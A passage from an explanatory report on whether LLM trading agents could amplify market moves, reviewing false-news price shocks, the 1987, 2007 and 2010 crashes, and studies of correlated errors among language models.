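| Hacked Associated Press tweet, 23 April 2013 | Dow fell about 1% | A few minutes | Within about ten minutes of the tweet |
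| False Eli Lilly tweet, 10 November 2022 | Lilly fell about 4% the next day | One trading day | By the end of the month |
| False Pentagon explosion report, 22 May 2023 | Dow fell about 0.25% | Four minutes | About three minutes later |
| False tariff-pause report, 7 April 2025 | S&P 500 went from more than 4% down to more than 3% up | Under an hour, with much of the rise in minutes | Most of the rise vanished soon after a denial |
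| Citrini essay, 22 February 2026 | Unclear | Days | No clear end point |

Emulex made computer networking equipment. Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old who had lost money shorting its shares, sent a fake press release to Internet Wire, a distribution service where he had once worked. The release said that the chief executive had resigned and that Emulex would restate its earnings. The share price fell most sharply after Bloomberg and other news services repeated the claims. Nasdaq then halted trading for about three hours, and the price recovered most of its loss when trading resumed. People wrote the release, passed it on and made most of the decisions to sell. The main automatic selling came from stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Investors who had left these orders suffered most, because they sold near the bottom and didn't own the shares when the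 price recovered.

Computers probably played a much larger part in 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The Dow began to fall almost at once, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost some $136 billion in value. Many traders blamed programs that scan news for alarming words. The speed of the fall makes this plausible, but other programs may have sold only because prices were falling, as some did in the Flash Crash of 2010. Market makers may also have withdrawn their offers to buy. Public price data can't separate these causes, so nobody outside the exchanges and regulators can say how much of the selling began with programs reading the tweet.

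The fake Eli Lilly tweet is weaker evidence that posts move prices than its reputation suggests. Someone paid for a verified Twitter account in the drug company's name and announced that insulin was now free. Many news reports linked the tweet to a fall of about 4 percent in Lilly's shares. But the tweet appeared while the market was open on Thursday, and the shares fell on Friday, when other healthcare stocks were also falling as investors moved into technology. A program that trades on tweets would very likely have reacted the same day. The tweet may have drawn attention to the price of insulin, a political risk for Lilly, but there is little sign that trading programs reacted to it.

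In May 2023, several verified accounts, including one posing as a Bloomberg news feed, spread a false report of an explosion near the Pentagon, with a picture of smoke that seems to have been AI-generated. The market fell slightly and recovered by about 10:13 a.m., roughly a quarter of an hour before the local fire department publicly denied the explosion. Something other than the denial evidently prompted the recovery, perhaps the fact that no major news organisation had confirmed an explosion at such a closely watched building. It isn't known how much of the selling or buying back was automatic.

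The largest of the market-wide moves was a rise in April 2025, when stocks had been falling sharply because of new US tariffs. Accounts on X falsely reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, had said the president was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. When asked about a pause in a television interview, Hassett had said that the decision was the president's. CNBC put the false headline on screen and Reuters repeated it. Stocks gained trillions of dollars in value, then lost it when the White House called the report fake news. In the steps that are known, people copied other people, and each repetition made the claim look better confirmed. Fast trading programs must have handled many of the orders, but their share of the decisions is unknown.

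Two days later, the president announced a pause much like the one in the false report, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5 percent. Investors had therefore correctly judged which way such news would move prices and roughly how important it was, but they had not checked whether the report was true. A system better at interpreting text would have made the same mistake unless it had also checked the interview.

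Unlike the other five, the Citrini essay contained no fake event. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a scenario in which AI replaces so many office workers that US unemployment passes 10 percent by 2028 and the stock market falls 38 percent. Lichtenberg reports that it spread widely on social media, although Citrini had presented it as a scenario, not a forecast. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) describes that week's market dip as perhaps the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

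The essay was only part of the cause. In the weeks before it appeared, investors had already wiped some $2 trillion off the value of software companies because they feared competition from Anthropic's Claude. The S&P 500 was down less than 2 percent over the month, so any effect on the whole market was modest. Economists quickly attacked the essay's argument. Tyler Cowen, for example, objected that if AI produced a flood of goods, prices would have to fall until people could afford them. But nobody could end the episode with a denial, as the White House did with the tariff report, because a scenario about 2028 can't be disproved in 2026.

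No public evidence shows that LLM agents caused any of these six moves. The first four came before such agents were widely available, and even the Citrini essay appeared three months before Robinhood let its customers connect agents to their accounts. Researchers have since replayed similar hoaxes to AI models, but none has yet occurred in a real market with a large share of LLM agents.

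## What happened when earlier trading programs acted alike?

Investors who relied on computers sold at about the same time and worsened a fall in prices in at least three well-documented episodes, none of which began with a social media post.

| Episode | What the sellers shared | Length of the fall | Who bought | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | A rule to sell as prices fell | Four trading days, with most of it on the last | Other pension funds, financial firms and traders, then companies buying their own shares | Central bank support, a halt in futures trading and the company purchases |
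| August 2007 | Similar holdings, often with borrowed money | Three days | Unknown | Probably the sellers finished |
| 6 May 2010 | A habit of cutting positions or stopping when prices moved fast | Minutes | Long-term investors and short-term traders | A five-second trading pause |

### Portfolio insurance and the 1987 crash

Portfolio insurance was a way to own shares while limiting the possible loss. A computer model calculated how much of a pension fund to hold in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. The fund sold shares when the market fell and bought them when it rose, a pure case of feedback trading.

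The real models came from the mathematics of options, but a simpler rule works in much the same way. Suppose a fund has $150 million, all in shares, and never wants to have less than $100 million. Its rule is:

shares to hold = 3 × (value of the fund − $100 million)

At the start this gives 3 × $50 million, or $150 million, so the fund does nothing. If share prices fall 10 percent, the fund is worth $135 million and the rule allows only $105 million in shares, so it sells $30 million. If prices fall another 10 percent, its shares are worth $94.5 million and the whole fund is worth $124.5 million. The rule now allows $73.5 million in shares, so the fund sells another $21 million.

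The first sale is 20 percent of the original portfolio. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the banker Nicholas Brady, investigated the crash for the US government. It found that a typical model required selling slightly more than 20 percent after a 10 percent fall.

The rule is sensible for one fund, because other investors can easily buy $30 million of shares. But by October 1987 such rules covered $60–90 billion, more than four times as much as at the start of the year, though still only about 2 percent of the US stock market. Some pension funds had also bought more shares than usual because they expected portfolio insurance to sell them in time to limit losses.

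The fall began with real news. On Wednesday 14 October the government reported a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, which pushed up interest rates. The same day, members of Congress filed a bill to remove tax benefits for company takeovers, and the shares of takeover candidates dropped. By Friday evening the market was down about 10 percent. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could see that the insurers were behind, and some sold first in the hope of buying back more cheaply.

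The insurers mostly sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500. These were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. When the futures became cheaper than the shares, arbitrageurs (traders who profit from price gaps between markets) bought futures in Chicago and sold shares in New York, which spread the fall in prices from the futures market to the stock market.

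On Monday 19 October 1987, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, more than 40 percent of futures trading excluding market makers. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of actual shares. One insurer sold $1.7 billion across the two markets. The Dow fell 22.6 percent that day. In the afternoon, the New York exchange's order system fell behind and many arbitrageurs stopped trading, so futures dropped far below the value of the shares. The gap made the shares look expensive and deterred potential buyers.

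The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms called the underlying mistake an "illusion of liquidity". Each insurer had planned as if it could sell easily, which would have been true if the others had not been selling too.

Even on Monday, pension funds without portfolio insurance bought almost $1.5 billion of shares, much more than they sold. Before trading opened on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash, and the Dow rose almost 200 points in the first hour. Then the selling resumed, and futures fell 27 percent between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m.

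At that point the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted futures trading for 50 minutes, which shut most portfolio insurers out of the market. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. Once futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This is probably the best evidence that the insurers' selling mattered, but the halt also removed the alarming futures prices from traders' screens, which may also have helped the Dow rise. Large companies then announced plans to buy back their own shares, worth more than $6 billion in total by the evening, and the Dow ended the day up 102 points.

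Portfolio insurance was only part of the cause. Portfolio insurers sold about $6 billion of the $41 billion of shares and futures traded on Monday. London was already down 10 percent by midday that day, before New York opened, though part of that drop was catching up after a storm had closed the London market on Friday. Most of the fall lasted, unlike in a flash crash. The Dow had been above 2,500 before the fall and settled between 1,900 and 2,000 in the following days. The auditing agency of the US Congress, the GAO (1988), pointed out that the Dow still finished 1987 higher than it began, so some of the drop may have corrected prices that had risen too far.

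### The quantitative funds of August 2007

By 2007 many hedge funds chose shares by computer and tried to be "market-neutral". Such a fund might own $10 million of Tarn and short $10 million of a rival appliance maker. If both shares fall 5 percent with the market, the fund loses $500,000 on Tarn and gains $500,000 on the rival. The fund makes money if Tarn does better than the rival.

In the second week of August, several of these funds had their worst losses ever. Press reports put the month's losses at 5 to 30 percent for some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds. Hedge funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, built a simple strategy to stand in for them. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and shorted those that had done better, taking larger positions in shares whose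 returns were further from the average. If the average share rose 1 percent and Tarn fell 2 percent, the strategy bought Tarn and shorted an equal dollar amount of a share that had risen 4 percent.

This usually makes money because such gaps tend to close. It loses money when somebody keeps selling the same shares for days, so its losses can reveal a large liquidation. Its returns that week were:

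| Date | $2 of positions per $1 of capital | $8 of positions per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Khandani and Lo chose the 8-to-1 version because competition had made the strategy less profitable. Its average daily return dropped from 0.57 percent in 1998 to 0.15 percent in 2006, so a fund would have needed almost four times as much in positions per dollar of capital to earn the same return as in 1998.

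Borrowing on this scale made both selling and holding dangerous. A fund that started with $100 million and followed the 8-to-1 strategy had about $75 million left on Thursday evening. It recovered to $93 million on Friday if it kept its positions, but to only $84 million if it halved them on Thursday night, perhaps because its lenders insisted.

In Khandani and Lo's explanation, a large fund or a bank's trading desk probably lost money on investments tied to US mortgages and needed cash. It sold a market-neutral portfolio of shares because it could do so quickly. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions pushed up the prices of shares that those funds had shorted. The other funds lost money on both sides and cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same directions.

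The funds could end up with similar holdings without copying one another. They had tested their ideas on the same historical data and found the same patterns, and many used the same commercial software to measure risk. Their behavior began as a correlated response and became feedback trading when losses forced them to sell.

The market index barely showed any of this in the first two days. A fund closing the positions in the example sells $10 million of Tarn and buys $10 million of the rival's shares, so its purchases and sales cancel out. If Tarn falls 5 percent and the rival rises 5 percent, the fund loses $1 million while an index that weights the two companies equally doesn't move. The S&P 500 rose on 7 and 8 August but fell almost 3 percent on 9 August, perhaps partly because funds that mainly owned shares had started to cut their risk too.

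Khandani and Lo (2008), in a second paper also titled *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, used records of individual trades to try to find when the selling began. They found signs that funds had been selling since July, with a burst on 1 August between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. From 8 August, traders who normally bought from hurried sellers also seem to have withdrawn some of their money, so the remaining sales moved prices more.

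It isn't clear who bought on 10 August. The forced sellers may have finished, or new investors may have noticed that some shares had become unusually cheap. Khandani and Lo warn in both papers that their evidence is indirect, but the rebound fits forced selling much better than bad news about the companies. The same strategy showed no unusual losses in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing after a crisis in bond markets. By 2007, trouble in one market could apparently spread to an unrelated one because the same firms were active in both.

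### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US shares were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, amid worries about Greek government debt, and there were fewer orders to buy than usual. The main events of the next half hour come from a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote it at length. In New York time:

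- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares it owns. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500.
- **2:41 to 2:45** The E-mini falls about 3 percent in four minutes.
- **2:45:28** Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's system pauses trading for five seconds.
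- **2:45:33** Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to recover.
- **3:08** The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the fall.

The selling program had no limit on price or time. Its only target was to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If they then passed contracts back and forth so quickly that volume tripled, it would try to sell 2,700, even if no new investors had arrived to buy. The designer had treated high volume as a sign of liquidity, but in a panic it can be a sign that liquidity is low.

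Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade within seconds or less and rarely hold large positions for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

Kirilenko and colleagues had account-level records of every E-mini trade for that day and the three before it. The high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell. They could trade contracts among themselves for a few minutes, but other traders eventually had to buy them.

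The high-frequency traders also behaved much as they had on the previous three days, so their programs don't seem to have malfunctioned. From second to second, these traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. The slower market makers usually did the reverse, but their behaviour changed during the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), a draft of the study, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

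These firms reacted to risk in similar ways. Each limited how much it would hold, and many had systems that stopped trading automatically when prices moved too fast. Pausing is prudent for one firm, but when many pause at once, almost no buyers are left.

The trouble then reached individual shares and exchange-traded funds, and lasted longer there. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Many came from ordinary customers, including people whose stop-loss orders had turned into orders to sell at any price. (US exchanges later introduced pauses for single shares.)

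The cause is still in dispute. Compliance Week reported that an early review by the two regulators found no sign of a typing error, hacking or terrorism. The regulators' later report gave the mutual fund company's program a central role. CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, disagreed and described the sales as genuine hedging of part of a $75 billion portfolio, according to *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010). CME had an interest in defending its market, and a legitimate sale can still move the price.

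The data firm Nanex argued that the program only waited for buyers to accept its price, which would make it a much less likely cause. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that about half its orders were for immediate sale.

Another suspect appeared in 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader. He placed large sell orders that he did not intend to fill, which made it look as if more people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His orders may have put off some buyers that day, but it is hard to believe that he alone caused the crash, especially since he had used similar tactics on many other days when no crash occurred.

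The timing suggests that the large sale was only part of the cause. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold most of the other 40,000 while the price was recovering. The market could evidently absorb sales of this size when enough buyers were present, and the price fell steeply when those buyers left.

### What carries over to LLM agents

Shared selling rules are also dangerous among LLM agents, at least in a simulation by Kohli in which agents hold 20 stocks and cash. Some agents follow automatic risk rules, such as selling half of their shares after a 15 percent loss. These rules caused the worst market-wide falls, which did not get worse when more agents used the same model. This is partly because, in the simulation, most agents respond to a model's change of opinion by moving money from one stock to another, whereas a risk rule moves it out of stocks altogether.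 An LLM that told all its users to hold cash could do more damage than the simulation allows. Still, the result fits the history fairly well, since the risk rules resemble portfolio insurance and the shared opinions lead to crowded holdings like those of 2007. A sell-off caused by shared opinions might also leave the index calm while particular stocks moved a lot.

Kohli also compared agents that check risk every day with automated advisers that have the same opinions but review each client about once a month. The agents' worst falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the advisers'. The advisers reviewed different clients on different days, which spread out the sales.

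LLM agents are slower than the trading programs of 2010. An agent that reads several posts and debates them with other agents may need a minute or more, and the steepest part of the Flash Crash lasted four minutes, so LLM agents are unlikely to drive a fall of that kind by themselves. They would have been fast enough to take part in the crises of 1987 and 2007, which developed over days. An agent can also place a stop-loss order in advance, which will execute at full speed even if the agent itself is slow.

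The ability to read could help. Portfolio insurance models took in only prices, so they couldn't check why prices had changed. An LLM agent that found no bad news about Tarn might conclude that a fund was selling for its own reasons, and buy. If enough agents did this, they would provide the buying that was missing in 2010. But reading also exposes agents to false reports, like the 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, and traders who understand a crash may still not try to stop it. In October 1987, some of the people who best understood portfolio insurance sold ahead of the sales they expected it to trigger.

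Another difference is that a few institutions did much of the selling in 1987, while AI agents at brokers such as Robinhood belong to many people with small accounts. These people bought their shares at different times and prices, so even if they all tell their agents to sell after a 5 percent loss, the sales will be spread out. A rule to sell after a 5 percent fall in one day is more dangerous because every account reaches that point at the same moment.

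The amounts are also tiny for now. The $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts is about a seventh of what one portfolio insurer sold on 19 October 1987, when the market was far smaller. To match portfolio insurance's 2 percent share of the US market, agents would need to control more than $1 trillion.

Most of these accounts probably trade without borrowed money, which removes the pressure that forced funds to sell in August 2007. Someone who owns Tarn outright can wait for the price to recover because no lender can make them sell. But Robinhood's agents can now trade options, which can lose their whole value after a modest move in the share price. Investors can also sell together without borrowing, as they did with portfolio insurance. Pension funds that could have waited sold anyway because they had agreed in advance to follow the rule.

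## Do different AI models draw the same conclusion from the same text?

Different AI models often reach the same conclusion from the same text, and when two are wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. It's less clear how far this applies to investing. The trading study with the highest figure can't distinguish a shared mistake from shared bad luck, and the largest study of news headlines found substantial disagreement.

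### How 1,000 investors can count as two

Suppose N investors each estimate the value of a Tarn share. An investor's error is the estimate minus the fundamental value. Assume that errors average zero over many stocks and that each investor's squared error averages σ², the variance. The correlation ρ is 0 if two investors' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

The effective number of independent investors follows from how much the group's average error varies:

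1. Add up the N errors and square the total. This gives N terms in which an error multiplies itself, and N(N − 1) terms in which it multiplies another investor's error.
2. A term of the first type averages σ², and a term of the second type averages ρσ².
3. The group's average error is the total divided by N, so divide everything by N². The variance of the average error is σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.
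4. For n fully independent investors, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 investors and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000 / 500.5, or about two.

Suppose each investor's estimate of Tarn is typically wrong by $5. If the errors are independent, the average of 1,000 estimates is typically wrong by 16 cents. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by $3.54, and it would still be wrong by about that much with a million investors.

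The reason is clearer if we write the variance as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N. The second term shrinks as more investors join, but the first doesn't depend on N. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, call ρσ² a floor on risk. Because of this floor, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation of errors | 10 investors count as | 1,000 investors count as | Upper limit |
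|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Human forecasters also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, which would limit even a very large crowd to the equivalent of about three to ten independent forecasters. A thousand AI agents should therefore be compared with a handful of independent investors, not a thousand.

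The same arithmetic applies to order flow. Suppose each of 1,000 agents is equally likely to buy or sell 100 Tarn shares. If they decide independently, most orders cancel out and the net flow is typically about 3,200 shares. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 71,000. In the earlier example, selling 10,000 shares at once lowered Tarn's price by 2 percent.

The formula leaves out a constant bias. If every model overvalues every stock by $3, the average is wrong by $3 even when the remaining errors are unrelated. The formula also gives all investors equal weight, although one fund may trade more than thousands of Robinhood customers combined.

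### Agreeing on wrong answers

Two good models will often agree just because both are right. If each answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 LLMs tested by Stanford, they did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choice. Among 349 LLMs tested by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

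Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by about 7 percentage points in the Hugging Face data and 2 in the Stanford data. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies, so investors may not get independent opinions by using better models.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because exam questions often include a tempting wrong answer that students will choose even if they never speak to one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. This comparison is a little unfair to voting, since nobody knows in advance which model will be best. On 98.4 percent of questions,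 at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often missed it.

If a thousand agents sell Tarn because they made an easy mistake in reading a post, the price falls whether or not people would have made the same mistake. But without testing people too, we can't tell whether replacing them with LLMs would make the problem worse.

### Six models read the same headlines

Models have more room to disagree about financial news because it has no answer key. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave 133,867 headlines about US companies from 2023 and 2024 to models from six providers. They used the same prompt for every model, set randomness to zero, and asked each model to label the likely effect on the share price as good, bad or unknown for the next day, week and month.

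One headline said that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and moving to a licensing partnership. In predictions for the next day, four models, including an OpenAI model accessed through Microsoft's Azure service, answered "good" because the sale would bring in cash or give AMC more flexibility. Another OpenAI model and Google's model answered "bad" because AMC would lose revenue or was pulling out of a market. In predictions for the next month, the two models that had answered "bad" switched to "good", the model from the French company Mistral switched to "bad", and the other three answered "unknown".

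AMC was a hard case, with the models disagreeing most about the next week. If bad counts as 1, unknown as 2 and good as 3, the six labels for a headline had an average standard deviation of 0.30 for the next day, 0.71 for the next week and 0.34 for the next month. Five "good" labels and one "unknown" would give 0.41, which is more than the next-day average, while three "good" and three "unknown" would give 0.55, which is still less than the next-week average.

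Cheng and colleagues describe the same figures as 12 to 39 percent of the average label and call the disagreement substantial. But those percentages depend on how the labels are numbered, and would be far smaller if the labels ran from 11 to 13. The models mostly agreed on the next-day labels, which probably matter most for a sudden price move.

The team also looked for a pattern in the disagreement by comparing the causes that the models gave for their labels on each year's 1,000 most disputed headlines. Models that chose the same label gave somewhat more similar causes. This is weak evidence of different reasoning, because a model writes its explanation to fit its label. The consistent differences between providers are stronger evidence. When the cause was technological, for example, Google's and Mistral's models were more likely to answer "good", while Anthropic's tended to answer "bad".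 Investors who use different providers may therefore keep disagreeing about certain types of news.

In *AI and Financial Fragility*, McClellan (2025) found much stronger agreement among eight LLMs from the US, Canada, France and China. The models predicted the share prices of nine companies and two index funds at horizons from a day to a year. Every pair of models had a positive average correlation, and the lowest was 0.27, between Claude and Mistral. OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek had a median correlation of 1.0.

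McClellan gave every model the stock's previous price, though, and the best simple forecast of tomorrow's price is close to today's. Eight models that all use this forecast will give nearly the same answer without sharing any mistake. Agreement was strongest for daily predictions, where the previous price is most useful. McClellan didn't measure accuracy, so it's unclear from the results whether the models made the same mistakes.

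There is better evidence that LLMs share one error. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs expected recent trends in individual stocks' returns to continue, although these returns tend to reverse over short periods. The LLMs were also too optimistic overall. According to a summary of the study by Princeton (2026), the error was largely common to all the LLMs tested. It persisted with simulated returns, so the models weren't recalling real price histories. Agents that share this error would tend to buy after a rise, which is feedback trading, even if nobody told them to follow prices.

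### Seven models make trading decisions

Ross and colleagues tried to remove justified agreement from trading decisions. They gave seven LLMs 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its fundamental value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the team averaged the answers.

Sensible models should all buy a share that is clearly cheap, so the team estimated how strongly each model's orders responded to the gap between price and value, and subtracted that response. They then compared what was left of the two models' orders in each of the 21 pairs.

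The variance of these leftovers was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over a very large group of models would reduce it only to 0.010. The ratio gives a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only about two independent models.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar leftovers. This held whether capability was measured by a ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers or by a test of knowledge and reasoning. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

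The result about companies is weak because the study lists only two models from each of four companies, so a panel of seven can include only three pairs from the same company. Kim and colleagues had far more models and did find that those from one company err more alike. The result about capability fits theirs, but the 21 pairs are not independent, since each model appears in six of them. Weak models may also answer erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model.

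The leftovers also aren't necessarily errors. Two models that both bought a little more after a favourable analyst's view would have similar leftovers, and both might be right. Real investors usually act on one answer, and averaging five removes some of the random variation that would make their decisions differ. So 0.48 probably overstates how often single decisions would be wrong together.

### Why trading records can exaggerate the problem

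Forecasts and trades have real outcomes, so researchers can check whether models are wrong together. But all the models are judged against the same outcome, which in itself creates a correlation between their errors.

Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro calculated each model's error on a question by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the model's probability of yes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three act like a single oracle with some noise.

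Two forecasters who know nothing and choose their probabilities independently at random can have errors that are even more correlated. Suppose their guesses average 40 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and 40 percent of the events happen. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to both forecasters' errors, and each forecaster's guesses add 0.04. The correlation of their errors is 0.24 / 0.28, or 0.86, compared with 0.77 for the three LLMs. The LLMs' correlation therefore does not by itself show that they draw similar conclusions. Spiro's better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

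Spiro faced a similar problem when testing whether LLMs had influenced people. On 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the LLMs' answers, but both were moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no significant influence, though the test was too small to rule out a modest one.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports the highest agreement. It examines a live record of daily Buy and Sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. All three models made a call on the same stock on the same day 189 times. All three calls were Buys in 97.0 percent of the cases in calm markets and in 95.6 percent of those after the market had fallen.

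A Buy counted as correct if the stock rose over about the next 20 trading days. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9 percent of the time, whereas three independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 64.9 percent of the time.

The record shows that asking two more models added almost nothing on those days, but it can't show that the three misread the news in the same way. Three programs that printed "Buy" every day without reading the news would all be right when a stock rose and all wrong when it fell, so their correlation would be exactly 1.

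Zhang also left out recommendations to hold, so the models were less alike than 0.96 suggests. If Claude's recommendation was Buy and DeepSeek's was Hold, Zhang's comparison excluded that day, although the two had disagreed. Over the whole record, Sells made up 27.5 percent of DeepSeek's calls and only 1.8 percent of Claude's. Most of DeepSeek's 205 Sells must have come on days when at least one of the other models made no call, since nearly all the joint calls were unanimous Buys.

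The 20-day periods also overlap. Calls on Monday and Tuesday share 19 of their 20 days, so one bad day for NVIDIA can make a month of Buys count as "errors" for all three models. The sample contains only about nine 20-day periods that don't overlap. Most of the stocks also move with the technology sector. The Nasdaq-100 index fell by almost 20 percent between 7 October and 20 November, and a fall like that can make Buys on many stocks wrong together, so that one market surprise is recorded as dozens of shared mistakes.

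A fairer test would include holds, use non-overlapping periods, subtract the market's return and measure whether the models favour the same stocks over others. It should also track actual trades. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied the standard measures of correlated trading to agents in live markets.

### Where the agreement comes from

Ross and colleagues subtract the justified response from a model's behaviour and divide the remainder into three parts. The first is common to all agents, for example because they all read the same commentary. The second is shared only by agents from the same model family, and the third is specific to a single agent.

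*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much copies of one model share errors. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded bets on which of two answers to a question was right. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. With 40 copies, the figure was still below 1.5.

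The copies could see the market price before they traded, so they could have copied one another. But when the team tested several small models separately, copies of the same model had nearly the same correlation, 0.68. Different models had a correlation of 0.40. If Ross and colleagues' division holds here, about 40 percent of the variation in errors was common to all the models, 28 percent was specific to the model and 32 percent was due to chance.

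The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so the common 40 percent includes traps that would catch many people. Investment decisions could give quite different numbers. Comparisons in which only one thing changes are more informative:

| What changed | Correlation before | Correlation after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning added to an 8-billion-parameter model | 0.56 | 0.80 | Begin and colleagues |
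| Preference tuning added to a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.47 | 0.75 | Begin and colleagues |
| Randomness setting raised from 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.54 | Begin and colleagues |
| Ten agents given different roles in their prompts | 0.60 | 0.44 | Begin and colleagues |
| Shared documents raised from none to all | 0.04 | 0.41 | Song |

Preference tuning trains a model to favour the answers that people, or another model, rated more highly. It appears to push a model towards one answer, so that copies of the model give the same answer more often. The two comparisons in the table use versions of the same model from before and after tuning, so they are good evidence that tuning caused the change. However, they compare copies of one model, so they don't show that tuning makes rival companies' models more alike.

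The effect of training data is harder to isolate. Copies of Llama already had an error correlation of 0.36 before any tuning. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, which may explain why they share some misconceptions, but no company has tested this by training two large models on separate bodies of text.

Prompts also affect how similarly models act. Apte's *Do LLM trading agents herd?* (2026) replays market events to several LLM traders with similar instructions and market signals. According to Wang and Saxena, it finds that shared prompts concentrate the traders' actions. This is a correlated response rather than herding. The effect of different roles in the table also suggests that prompts matter.

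For social media, the text that agents retrieve may matter most. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song had agents trade cryptocurrencies in a replay of minute-by-minute prices. The agents couldn't communicate, and all saw the same market data. Song varied only the share of retrieved documents that they had in common. When they shared no documents, their actions had a correlation of 0.04, so even a large group would be equivalent to at most 25 independent traders. When they shared all documents, the correlation was 0.41 and the limit fell to 2.4. Profits did not systematically improve with more sharing, which suggests that the agents weren't converging on better decisions.

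A single line in a shared document can also have a large effect on models' conclusions. *Fin-Bias* (2026) had LLMs rate investments from analysts' reports, with and without the analyst's own rating. Including the rating made nearly all the models more likely to match it. But leading commercial models already matched it in most cases without seeing it, perhaps because the analyst's arguments led them to the same conclusion.

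Market shares matter here through the Herfindahl index, the chance that two random users share a provider. If users of one provider have Begin and colleagues' correlation of 0.68 and all others have 0.40, the average correlation is:

ρ = 0.68 × index + 0.40 × (1 − index)

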